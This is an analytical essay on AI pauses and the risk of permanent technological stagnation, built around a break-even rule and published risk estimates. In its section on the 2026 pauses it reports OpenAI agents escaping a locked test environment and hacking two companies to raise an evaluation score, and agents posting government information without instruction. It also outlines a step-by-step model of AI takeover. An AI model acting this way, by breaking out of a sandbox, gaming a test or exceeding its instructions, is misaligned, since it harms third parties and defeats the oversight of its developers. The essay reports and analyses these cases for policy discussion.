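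Under this plan, more capable researchers would offset some of the loss from a shrinking population. But if the method were genetic engineering of embryos, the first of these researchers would start work about 25 years after the program began, and the pause would have to last at least that long. If the enhancement failed, the treaty would stay in force, and the plan offers no other way to end it. The strongest point in the plan's favor is that its supporters have a reason to end the ban, as the biologists of the 1970s did. Unlike in the 1970s, though, later governments would make the decision, and they might not share that reason.

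#### Conditions for lifting a ban

Some advocates have proposed conditions for ending a ban. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence that would end only once most scientists agreed that people could build and control it safely, and the public strongly supported it. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, and they are far from agreement. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

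The most detailed conditions come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and propose an agreement led by the United States and China. Restrictions might end when four things are in place:

- a research field with a record, over years, of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
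- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- an AI project under worldwide monitoring that proceeds with caution

World leaders might add further conditions for ending the ban, about unemployment, concentrated power or the stability of relations between states. Each addition makes an early end less likely, because the ban lasts until the slowest condition is met. If there were four conditions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being met in any year, each would take 20 years on average, but meeting all four would take about 41. With eight conditions, the average would be about 53 years. A long list protects against a careless restart, but every item also gives opponents of AI another reason to say that it is too early to lift the ban.

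Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that planning for a long halt lets leaders choose a shorter one later. Bostrom's mechanisms suggest the reverse mistake is also possible, in which leaders plan a short halt but extend it each time it is due to end.

The MIRI agreement would let existing AI chips and models stay in use under inspection, a design choice that makes permanent stagnation less likely. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for some models released in 2025. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A country would then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would make cheating much harder but would also make an agreed restart take that long. By leaving the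 hardware in place, they accept a greater chance that the agreement breaks down in return for a smaller chance that the world loses the capacity to resume.

The agreement's ban on research has the opposite effect. By one estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After ten years at that rate, developers would need about one 59,000th of the computing power they need now, and inspectors could no longer find training runs by looking for large data centers. The ban is meant to prevent this. But perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and over several decades most of them would retire without having trained successors. A long halt could lose the practical knowledge of such a small group of specialists.

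### Competition

Several people who disagree about most other things expect rivalry to end a pause. Bostrom expects this in most cases, except where a single actor is dominant or an international body has wide discretion over timing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the ban on others, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

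A pause might fail even if its members fully agreed to it. Countries outside the agreement might continue development, and members might run secret projects. Leaders could come to fear a covert project so much that they cancelled the agreement and built a superintelligence themselves, ending the pause in a way its supporters did not want.

How quickly rivalry would break a worldwide ban depends on how well the ban was enforced. Suppose that five states could build advanced AI and that each has a 2 percent chance per year of breaking the agreement. The agreement would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving any given year, but less than a 1 percent chance of surviving fifty years. If enforcement cut each state's yearly chance to 0.2 percent, the agreement would have a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty years. These figures are illustrative, but they show why competition offers little reassurance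 that a well-enforced ban would end, since the measures that stop a rogue project would also stop rival states.

On LessWrong, a critic of Bostrom's paper gave a different reason to doubt that a pause would be permanent: no realistic global pause would have a fixed length, and it would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. The second condition could be met without proof of safety. An aging population without enough workers, or a disease that only better AI seemed likely to cure, could persuade governments to accept a risk they had earlier refused. But the argument depends on people continuing to think of AI as something they are missing, and after a century they might not.

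### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, public discussion of AI pauses was about proposals that nobody had carried out. An open letter in March 2023 called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but none of the leading laboratories stopped.

OpenAI was the first to pause, after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. The company revealed the incident on July 21, 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause model training. He later said AI development might have to slow to give society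 time to prepare for the new capabilities.

OpenAI gave details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the incident, it stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored the work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence that the model behaved as intended. OpenAI reported great cost and delay, and estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

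Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its existing safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that made OpenAI pause, and noted that neither company was stopping. This put OpenAI in the position Bostrom describes for a leading developer, since a competitor could gain on it during each week of its pause.

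The second halt came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it on September 26, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, they found public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI gave no date for resuming. It said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to its own judgment, and it expected to have to pause again.

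OpenAI's two pauses are the only direct evidence of how a leading AI company behaves when it stops. OpenAI was under pressure from customers, rivals and its own researchers to resume, and it could decide alone that it was ready, so neither pause is much evidence of what a government would do after imposing a halt. The pause in reinforcement learning ended after two weeks, which is some evidence against the claim that a pause tends to continue by default, although OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company described it. The same facts also raise the worry that a company under commercial pressure may be confident too soon.

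OpenAI expects further pauses, which suggests a third pattern of repeated temporary halts, between a single short halt and a permanent one. If a company stopped some of its work for two weeks out of every eight, that work would advance at about three-quarters of its former speed. This slower growth would not threaten to leave civilization below technological maturity.

### Proposals for a slower pace

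More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026. By August 2 it had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post in the newsletter thezvi.

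The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for a pause, so their request needed no end date. But the choice of tools could affect how long a later pause lasts. Reliable ways to check what rivals are doing would make a short, dated agreement between the United States and China possible, since neither would have to trust the other. They would also make a tight global ban enforceable, the kind of halt Bostrom considers most likely to become permanent.

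In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework at once and to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. This is an end condition, but nobody can measure safety and capability on one scale, and the laboratories would have to judge for themselves whether they had met it.

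A fixed waiting period would end without anyone having to judge when to lift it. Suppose a law made developers wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If they produced such a model every six months and did no other work during the wait, each cycle would take nine months, and progress would slow to two-thirds of its former speed.

A temporary pause would be very unlikely to cause permanent stagnation, because it would end unless someone acted to extend it. But a government power to block risky training could become a ban if a regulator blocked one model after another, even if each decision seemed sensible on its own. Whether that happened would depend on the standards for using the power and on how easily a company could challenge a refusal.

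If a company needs approval before releasing a model, an agency that does nothing keeps the model off the market, whereas if the government must act to block a model, inaction lets it through. Requiring approval is therefore closer to Barnett's third route, in which strict rules work as a ban, although a rule that covered only release would not by itself stop a company from training a model. A deadline for each decision would reduce the danger of a ban through inaction.

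| Pause or proposal | End date | End condition | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | None, but at least six months | Shared safety rules, to be written during the pause | The laboratories, or governments if they stepped in |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | None | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | None | None | All member countries together |
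| MIRI agreement | None | Proven alignment research, consensus, controls on misuse, a monitored project | A council led by the United States and China |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | None known in advance; lasted two weeks | Stronger security and monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | None announced | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Asks for tools, not a pause | None | Does not apply |
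| State lawmakers' pacing framework | None | Safety progress demonstrably ahead | The laboratories together |

Whether the United States adopts any rule of this kind depends partly on Donald Trump, who dislikes the idea. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, Trump agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reports that he also told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. An American moratorium is unlikely to begin while that view holds in Washington. That view could change quickly after a serious accident, and a law written in a hurry after an accident is the most likely to lack terms for its own repeal.

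## How writers weigh stagnation against catastrophe

Most people who argue about slowing AI think an AI catastrophe and permanent stagnation would both be disasters, but they disagree about how likely each one is, how much a slowdown would change the odds, and how bad a stagnant future would be. A break-even rule makes their positions easier to compare, although few of them give all the numbers needed to apply it.

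### A break-even rule

The rule is only an illustration. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance of an AI catastrophe without a slowdown.
- d is the amount by which a slowdown lowers that chance.
- s is the chance that the slowdown brings permanent stagnation, assuming that no AI catastrophe happens.
- v is the value of a stagnant future as a share of the value of a good one.

Count a good future as 1 and an AI catastrophe as 0. Without a slowdown, the future is worth 1 − p on average. With one, humanity avoids an AI catastrophe with probability 1 − p + d, and the future it then gets is worth 1 − s(1 − v) on average. The slowdown is worth it when the product of these two terms is larger than 1 − p, which means when

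s(1 − v) < d ÷ (1 − p + d)

Suppose v is near 0, so that stagnation is almost as bad as extinction. If a slowdown halves a 10 percent risk, d is 0.05, and the slowdown is worthwhile if its chance of causing permanent stagnation is below about 5 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.05). If it halves a 50 percent risk, d is 0.25, and the limit rises to about 33 percent (0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.33).

Even a slowdown that removed all the AI risk would be worth it only if its chance of ending in permanent stagnation were lower than the chance of an AI catastrophe without it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent should therefore refuse any slowdown with more than a 3 percent chance of ending in permanent stagnation.

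The same test applies to each extension of a pause. If a pause has already cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5, an extension that cuts it to 4.5 percent is worthwhile only if it adds no more than about a 0.5 percent chance of stagnation. The test leaves out the harm from delay, which matters a great deal to people alive now, and any other dangers humanity faces in the meantime.

### Stagnation as the greater danger

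The economist Tyler Cowen made the case against slowing down in the headline of his October 2020 Marginal Revolution post, *Stagnation is the real risk*. The post is mostly an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay in *Works in Progress*, and it gives no probabilities. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation*, his own summary of the essay, that "it is stagnation that is risky".

In terms of the rule, Aschenbrenner sets v near 0 because he expects a stagnant world to destroy itself. His reasoning doesn't rely on a shortage of future people or wealth, so it could persuade someone who would be content with today's standard of living. But he compares permanent stagnation with growth in general, and he doesn't estimate s, the chance that slowing AI would lead to permanent stagnation.

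James Pethokoukis, a journalist who favors faster progress, applied the argument to AI in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* (2025), where he ends by warning that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all." He relies on the models of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who were responding to the worry, which they trace to Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord, that faster technology would make the time of perils worse. Pethokoukis adds that rich, inventive countries can solve problems as they arise, without perfect foresight. That is a good argument about dangers that a society survives and learns from, but it has little bearing on extinction.

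Aschenbrenner is one of the best-known defenders of growth, but he does not think AI should simply be developed as fast as possible. Pethokoukis reports that Aschenbrenner sees extreme danger in racing through a sudden leap in AI ability. He gave this warning in a long 2024 essay, which called for tighter security at AI laboratories and a joint project between government and industry.

In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), Jason Crawford compared the existential risk and progress studies movements by picturing humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides think the trip is good and that faster is better as long as the car does not crash. People who study existential risk think the car is out of control and want better steering before any acceleration. People in progress studies think the car is already slowing down and want to speed it up again,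 with better steering as a secondary aim.

Crawford also asked how much progress the other side would give up for a given reduction in existential risk. One reply in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* was that the movement has no uniform answer. Crawford has not given an answer himself, because he thinks people are too poor at predicting and controlling future risks. But people still have to decide whether to slow down, and anyone who opposes a slowdown is acting as if s(1 − v) were larger than d ÷ (1 − p + d), whether or not they estimate these quantities.

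He does not oppose safety measures. In 2023, on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, he discussed safety as a part of progress, along with insurance, subsidies and rewards for finding flaws in AI systems.

### Scott Alexander's two numbers

In 2023, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made one of the few explicit comparisons of the two risks while summarizing a debate among effective altruists about pausing AI. He wrote that "there's a ~20% chance of AI destroying the world." If AI never arrives, he sees "a 50%+ chance in the next 100 years" that "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela." He thinks an engineered pathogen is the most likely killer. If that doesn't happen, he expects stagnation, authoritarian government and falling fertility to impoverish the world and weaken its institutions over several generations.

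Although Alexander put the risk with AI at 20 percent and the risk without it at 50 percent, he did not conclude that humanity should hurry. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds with AI a good deal without adding much to the risk of social collapse. The rule supports him. His 50 percent is not s, the chance that a pause would prevent AI from ever arriving, which is small for a short pause. It describes what would happen if AI never came, so it is closer to 1 − v over the next century. If a pause halved a 20 percent risk and v were 0.5, the pause would be worth up to a 22 percent chance that AI never arrived. Over many centuries, continuing dangers would presumably push v toward 0, and that limit would fall to about 11 percent.

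One commenter found the evidence Alexander had linked for decline weak. Some of it concerned slower growth, which is not collapse, and some concerned the rising cost of services such as education, which has accompanied rapid growth for two hundred years. Alexander's earlier essay on fertility had argued that the world's population would still be growing slightly in 2100. Demographers have since become more pessimistic, so the fertility part of his argument is stronger now than it was in 2023. His figure of 50 percent remains a personal judgment.

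Matthew Barnett, who forecast an indefinite pause in the same debate, thought Alexander was inconsistent to take civilizational decline seriously but dismiss a lasting global ban. Alexander answered that he could imagine a halt without a police state, in which regulators slowed chips and algorithms so much that civilization lost its ability to innovate before AI could run on a laptop. He noted that California had nearly stopped building houses without anyone planning it. Barnett replied that an AI ban, unlike a housing ban, can't tolerate exceptions, because it fails if companies can train their systems in Switzerland.

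### The estimates of MacAskill, Ord and the forecasters

William MacAskill gave the best-known probability of stagnation in an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues from the number of researchers and the size of the population that progress may fade. He wrote that "the stagnation scenario is most likely" this century and put it at "35 percent." He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at "around 3 percent this century." The forecaster Eli Lifland quoted and criticized the stagnation estimate on his blog, Foxy Scout, in September 2022.

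MacAskill puts the chance that economic growth slows down, perhaps temporarily, at 35 percent. He illustrates how long this might last with a 90 percent chance of a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance of ten thousand years, which averages more than a thousand years. If those were his actual estimates, the chance of a ten-thousand-year stagnation would be about 3.5 percent.

Lifland estimated a 5 percent chance of stagnation this century. Five members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters chosen for their past accuracy, gave the same combined forecast, though Lifland was one of the five and their individual answers ranged from 1 to 10 percent. Lifland expected stagnation to last 600 years on average if it came, and gave less than a 2 percent chance that it would last ten thousand. He argued that a stagnation that long would require world culture to stay uniform for millennia, and that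 a few countries would probably try cloning or genetic enhancement before then. He put the chance of AI takeover this century at 35 percent, and Samotsvety put it at 25 percent by 2100.

| Source | Chance of AI catastrophe | Chance of stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 10 within a century | None given |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Above 10% by 2070 | None given |
| MacAskill, 2022 | About 3% this century | 35% this century, for slower economic growth |
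| Lifland, 2022 | 35% this century | 5% this century, on the same definition |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% by 2100 | 5% this century, on the same definition |
| Alexander, 2023 | About 20%, no date | Above 50% within 100 years if AI never arrives, counting extinction and decline |

None of these figures is s. The closest estimate is the chance of stagnation in a century without advanced AI, which Lifland calculated from both sets of numbers. He read MacAskill's endnote as giving about a 33 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. That leaves a 67 percent chance of a century without it, and stagnation would account for 35 of those 67 points, or about 52 percent. Lifland himself gave an 80 percent chance of transformative AI, and stagnation would account for 5 of the remaining 20 points, or 25 percent.

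Suppose governments banned advanced AI for the rest of the century, and only a stagnation of ten thousand years counts as permanent. On MacAskill's numbers, including his example of how long stagnation might last, s is about 5 percent. His chance of an AI takeover is only 3 percent, so with v near 0 the ban would not be worth it even if it removed the whole risk. On Lifland's numbers, s is at most 0.5 percent, and halving a 35 percent risk is worth up to a 21 percent chance of stagnation, so the ban would easily be worth it. Both calculations probably overstate s, because other research is likely to have slowed too if AI proves too hard to build this century, but it need not slow if governments forbid AI.

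MacAskill also questions whether an AI takeover should be valued at 0. It might not kill everyone, and the AI systems would carry on a civilization whose value he calls an open question. If that civilization were worth half as much as a good future, halving a 10 percent takeover risk would justify accepting only about a 2.6 percent chance of stagnation, instead of 5 percent. Lifland is at least 95 percent sure that such a civilization would be bad.

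In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said "I've really changed my view on AI timelines" and that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. His estimate of the risk of stagnation depended on a two-in-three chance that transformative AI would not come this century, so it would presumably be lower now.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, including a one-in-ten chance from unaligned AI. His table of risks has no line for stagnation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2022), Alexander paraphrased MacAskill's worry about stagnation as buying many lottery tickets for world destruction. Like Aschenbrenner's argument, this worry concerns exposure to other risks, which Ord's table includes directly.

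### The argument in late 2026

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, directly rejected the stagnation worry in *Live disagreements with people around me*, published on November 10, 2026. She wrote that if AI development stopped, "the risk of not starting up again for an extremely long time is low". She compared people who worry about this risk to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She argued that people will not forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters believe.

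If s were 1 percent and p were 10 percent, a pause would only need to lower the AI risk by about 0.9 percentage points to be worth it, which is why Grace can treat too much regulation as a far smaller problem than too little. Her reason also fits a short pause well, because nearly everyone who knew how to build AI would still be working. It is weaker for a pause of two centuries, since people could still remember and want AI but be too few to finish building it.

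Three weeks later, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argued the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Wolajacy calls never developing superintelligence "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk" and argues that a pause would probably bring it about. On this view, AI has advanced quickly because investment keeps growing, and investment depends on momentum. Once a pause frightened the markets, AI would enter a "winter", when money and interest disappear, and only steadily improving chips would keep it advancing.

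This is a good reason to expect a pause to last longer than planned, but it does not show that the pause would be permanent. If spending on AI training fell to a thousandth of its present level while the price of computing kept halving every two or three years, the same training would become affordable again in 20 to 30 years. The field has also recovered from earlier winters, in the 1970s and around 1990. A winter would become permanent only if chips stopped improving as well, which would take a much broader decline in research. For people who care mainly about those alive today, though, a delay of 30 years might be nearly as bad as wolajacy says.

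Writers also disagree about how much economic growth a pause would prevent. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was a single technology, but most later progress depended on it, and the writer expects AI to account for nearly all growth before long. A commenter replied that if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise to more than 5 percent a year as companies put existing systems into robots and other uses. The writer doubted this, partly because a limit on chips would also slow robotics. If the commenter is right, the world economy would grow faster under a freeze than it does now, and s would be very small for decades.

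Joe Carlsmith, who estimated AI risk in 2022 and now works at Anthropic, argued for restraint in March 2026 in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He says a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably slow down considerably as it approached transformative AI, despite the harm delay would do to people now alive and to humanity's security. He says people who admit survival might require restraint but oppose it anyway are in effect saying that, if it does, "our plan is to die." His main worries about restraint in practice are that an international regime would concentrate power and that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. He especially wants the world to build the ability to stop, in case evidence of danger grows. This is attractive under the break-even rule because preparing to stop adds little to s until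 the world actually stops.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan for pacing AI on November 30, and Lifland (2026) answered it the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making it that small would take "many years of slowdown" and an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to negotiate one, and resume slowly if China refused. So they disagree much more about d, how much safety each year of delay adds, than about s.

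Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancing human intelligence during a halt, and write in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that humanity "doesn't need to buy time forever". Alexander also thinks genetic enhancement could change humanity's prospects, but he expects it to be even easier to ban than AI.

### How bad a stagnant future would be

The value of v can matter as much as any probability. One way to measure it is to ask what risk of extinction would be worth taking to escape a plateau. If someone would accept a risk of up to x, then a stagnant future is worth 1 − x of a good one to them. The timing models of Bostrom and Jones can therefore supply values of v:

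| What counts | v | Largest s worth accepting to halve a 10% risk | Largest s worth accepting to halve a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible future lives | About 0 | 5% | 33% |
| Existing people, who could live 1,400 years with superintelligence | 0.03 | 5% | 34% |
| The same, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 0.56 | 12% | 76% |
| Existing people, who would gain only income (Jones, with γ at 2) | 0.86 | 38% | Any |
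| A plateau as good as continued progress | 1 | Any | Any |

In the three middle rows, s has to include any halt that outlasts the people now alive.

Those who put v near 0 usually count all possible future lives. An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 argues that a world without advanced AI would stagnate forever. In that world, humanity might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, with welfare much like today's, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wiped it out. If that future realized a ten-millionth of one percent of humanity's potential, the loss would be "in the same ballpark" as extinction. OpenAI's Sam Altman has similarly said that the alternative to making advanced AI go well is to "wait for the asteroid to hit."

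The arithmetic is sound for someone who adds up lives across the universe. The essay's claim that stagnation would be perpetual is much weaker, because it assumes that problems such as interstellar travel are practically impossible to solve without AI. The record of natural disasters suggests that a stable population would have much longer than 100,000 years to work on them.

Cremer and Kemp reject the standard by which a technological plateau counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that Bostrom's goal of technological maturity rests on three uncommon beliefs: that technology should carry people beyond their present biology, that more happy lives are always better, and that effects on the distant future should usually decide what people do now. They point out that, by Bostrom's definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable,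 equitable life without major new technology are both existential catastrophes. They think most people would find it strange to treat these as morally equivalent.

To show how unusual the beliefs are, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the broad group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp also criticize Ord's attempt to avoid the problem by speaking only of humanity's "potential." Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before it reflects at length on what that potential is, but they reply that people cannot identify threats to a potential they have not yet defined.

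They concede that an unpopular moral view may still be correct. But they object to a small, powerful group choosing risks for everyone based on values that few others share, and they want citizens to deliberate about which futures are worth which risks. That is a strong argument against using v = 0 to set public policy, but it doesn't establish what v should be. Their example also makes the plateau look as good as it could, because it lasts a billion years. A plateau that kept today's nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would probably end much sooner, so people who liked it would lose most of those years.

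Other writers see a smaller or steadier economy as good in itself. Aschenbrenner's summary quotes the climate activist Greta Thunberg denouncing "fairy tales of eternal economic growth." Cremer and Kemp add that someone who cares most about freedom, equality or virtue may not find a future without industry abhorrent. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum described a world in which humans stay the dominant species for more than ten thousand years and never build human-level AI. After discussion, its author stopped believing that anyone could stall technology permanently, but this doesn't affect how good such a world would be. A steady economy could reduce poverty only by sharing existing wealth, which has been much harder politically than sharing growth.

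Some people who want to ban smarter-than-human AI expect to lose much less than "stagnation" suggests. They would keep building AI tools that remain under human control and use them in medicine and science. If these tools worked well, v would be higher, and humanity might even approach technological maturity, though more slowly.

Another participant in the forum's debates proposed discussing extinction and stagnation separately. Nearly every moral view gives a reason to prevent extinction, but only a few treat a comfortable plateau as a disaster of similar size. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, by contrast, is to maximize the chance of an "OK outcome," meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It counts both extinction and a plateau as existential catastrophes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule, partly because futures differ in value by degrees.

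Slowdowns might improve the future in ways that d leaves out. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does. If the chance of survival is 99 percent and the surviving future reaches only 1 percent of its possible value, raising that value to 100 percent would gain almost 10,000 times as much as removing the remaining risk. If a slowdown left the AI risk unchanged but gave people time to build better institutions, and these made a good future 10 percent more valuable, the slowdown would be worth up to about a 9 percent chance of permanent stagnation. A badly run slowdown that concentrated power could reduce the future's value by as much.

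### What the estimates are worth

Writers reach these numbers in very different ways. Lifland's 35 percent for AI takeover follows a method that Carlsmith designed, which multiplies the chances of six steps, each assuming the ones before it:

1. Companies can build and afford AI that plans, acts and understands its situation well enough to gain power, by 2100: 80 percent.
2. They have strong reasons to build and use it: 85 percent.
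3. Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use: 75 percent.
4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 90 percent.
5. They permanently disempower humanity: 80 percent.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

Lifland first published an estimate of 40 percent because he had multiplied the six numbers incorrectly. Writing out the steps let readers see where they disagreed, but the product is very sensitive to small changes in each step's probability. Six steps at 90 percent each give a total of 53 percent, while six at 70 percent give 12 percent. Lifland said further thought could move his estimate anywhere between 10 and 90 percent.

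Ord's estimate for AI relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which Cremer and Kemp consider a questionable way to measure existential risk. They also note that journalists often report his one-in-six figure as the chance of extinction, although it includes other ways of losing humanity's potential. A commenter on Lifland's review thought the number had spread so widely that it discouraged independent thinking. Lifland replied that people should keep sharing numbers but say how easily new evidence would change them. Stagnation estimates have had less scrutiny, and MacAskill's appears in an endnote.

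In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

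Some forecasters erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland helped write, predicted very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July. Todd's estimate is 70 to 90 percent, close enough to make the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

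This record weakens MacAskill's 2022 estimate of stagnation, which depended on transformative AI probably not arriving this century. It also affects s, because the sooner dangerous AI arrives, the sooner any pause would begin and the more researchers the world would have during and after it. But the record does not test anyone's estimate of catastrophe. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so even good forecasts of AI's abilities are a poor guide to its effects on the world. Nobody will ever be able to score a forecast that stagnation is permanent, either.

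Superforecasters, the group that did worst at predicting AI progress, have also given some of the lowest estimates of AI risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. With v near 0, halving the risk would justify accepting at most a 0.2 percent chance of permanent stagnation on the superforecasters' estimate, and 1.5 percent on the experts'. Todd's results are a reason to raise such estimates to the extent that they came from expecting slow progress, but not to adopt the highest ones, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think it will go well. Amodei holds both views, and company leaders like him made some of the most accurate forecasts that Todd scored.
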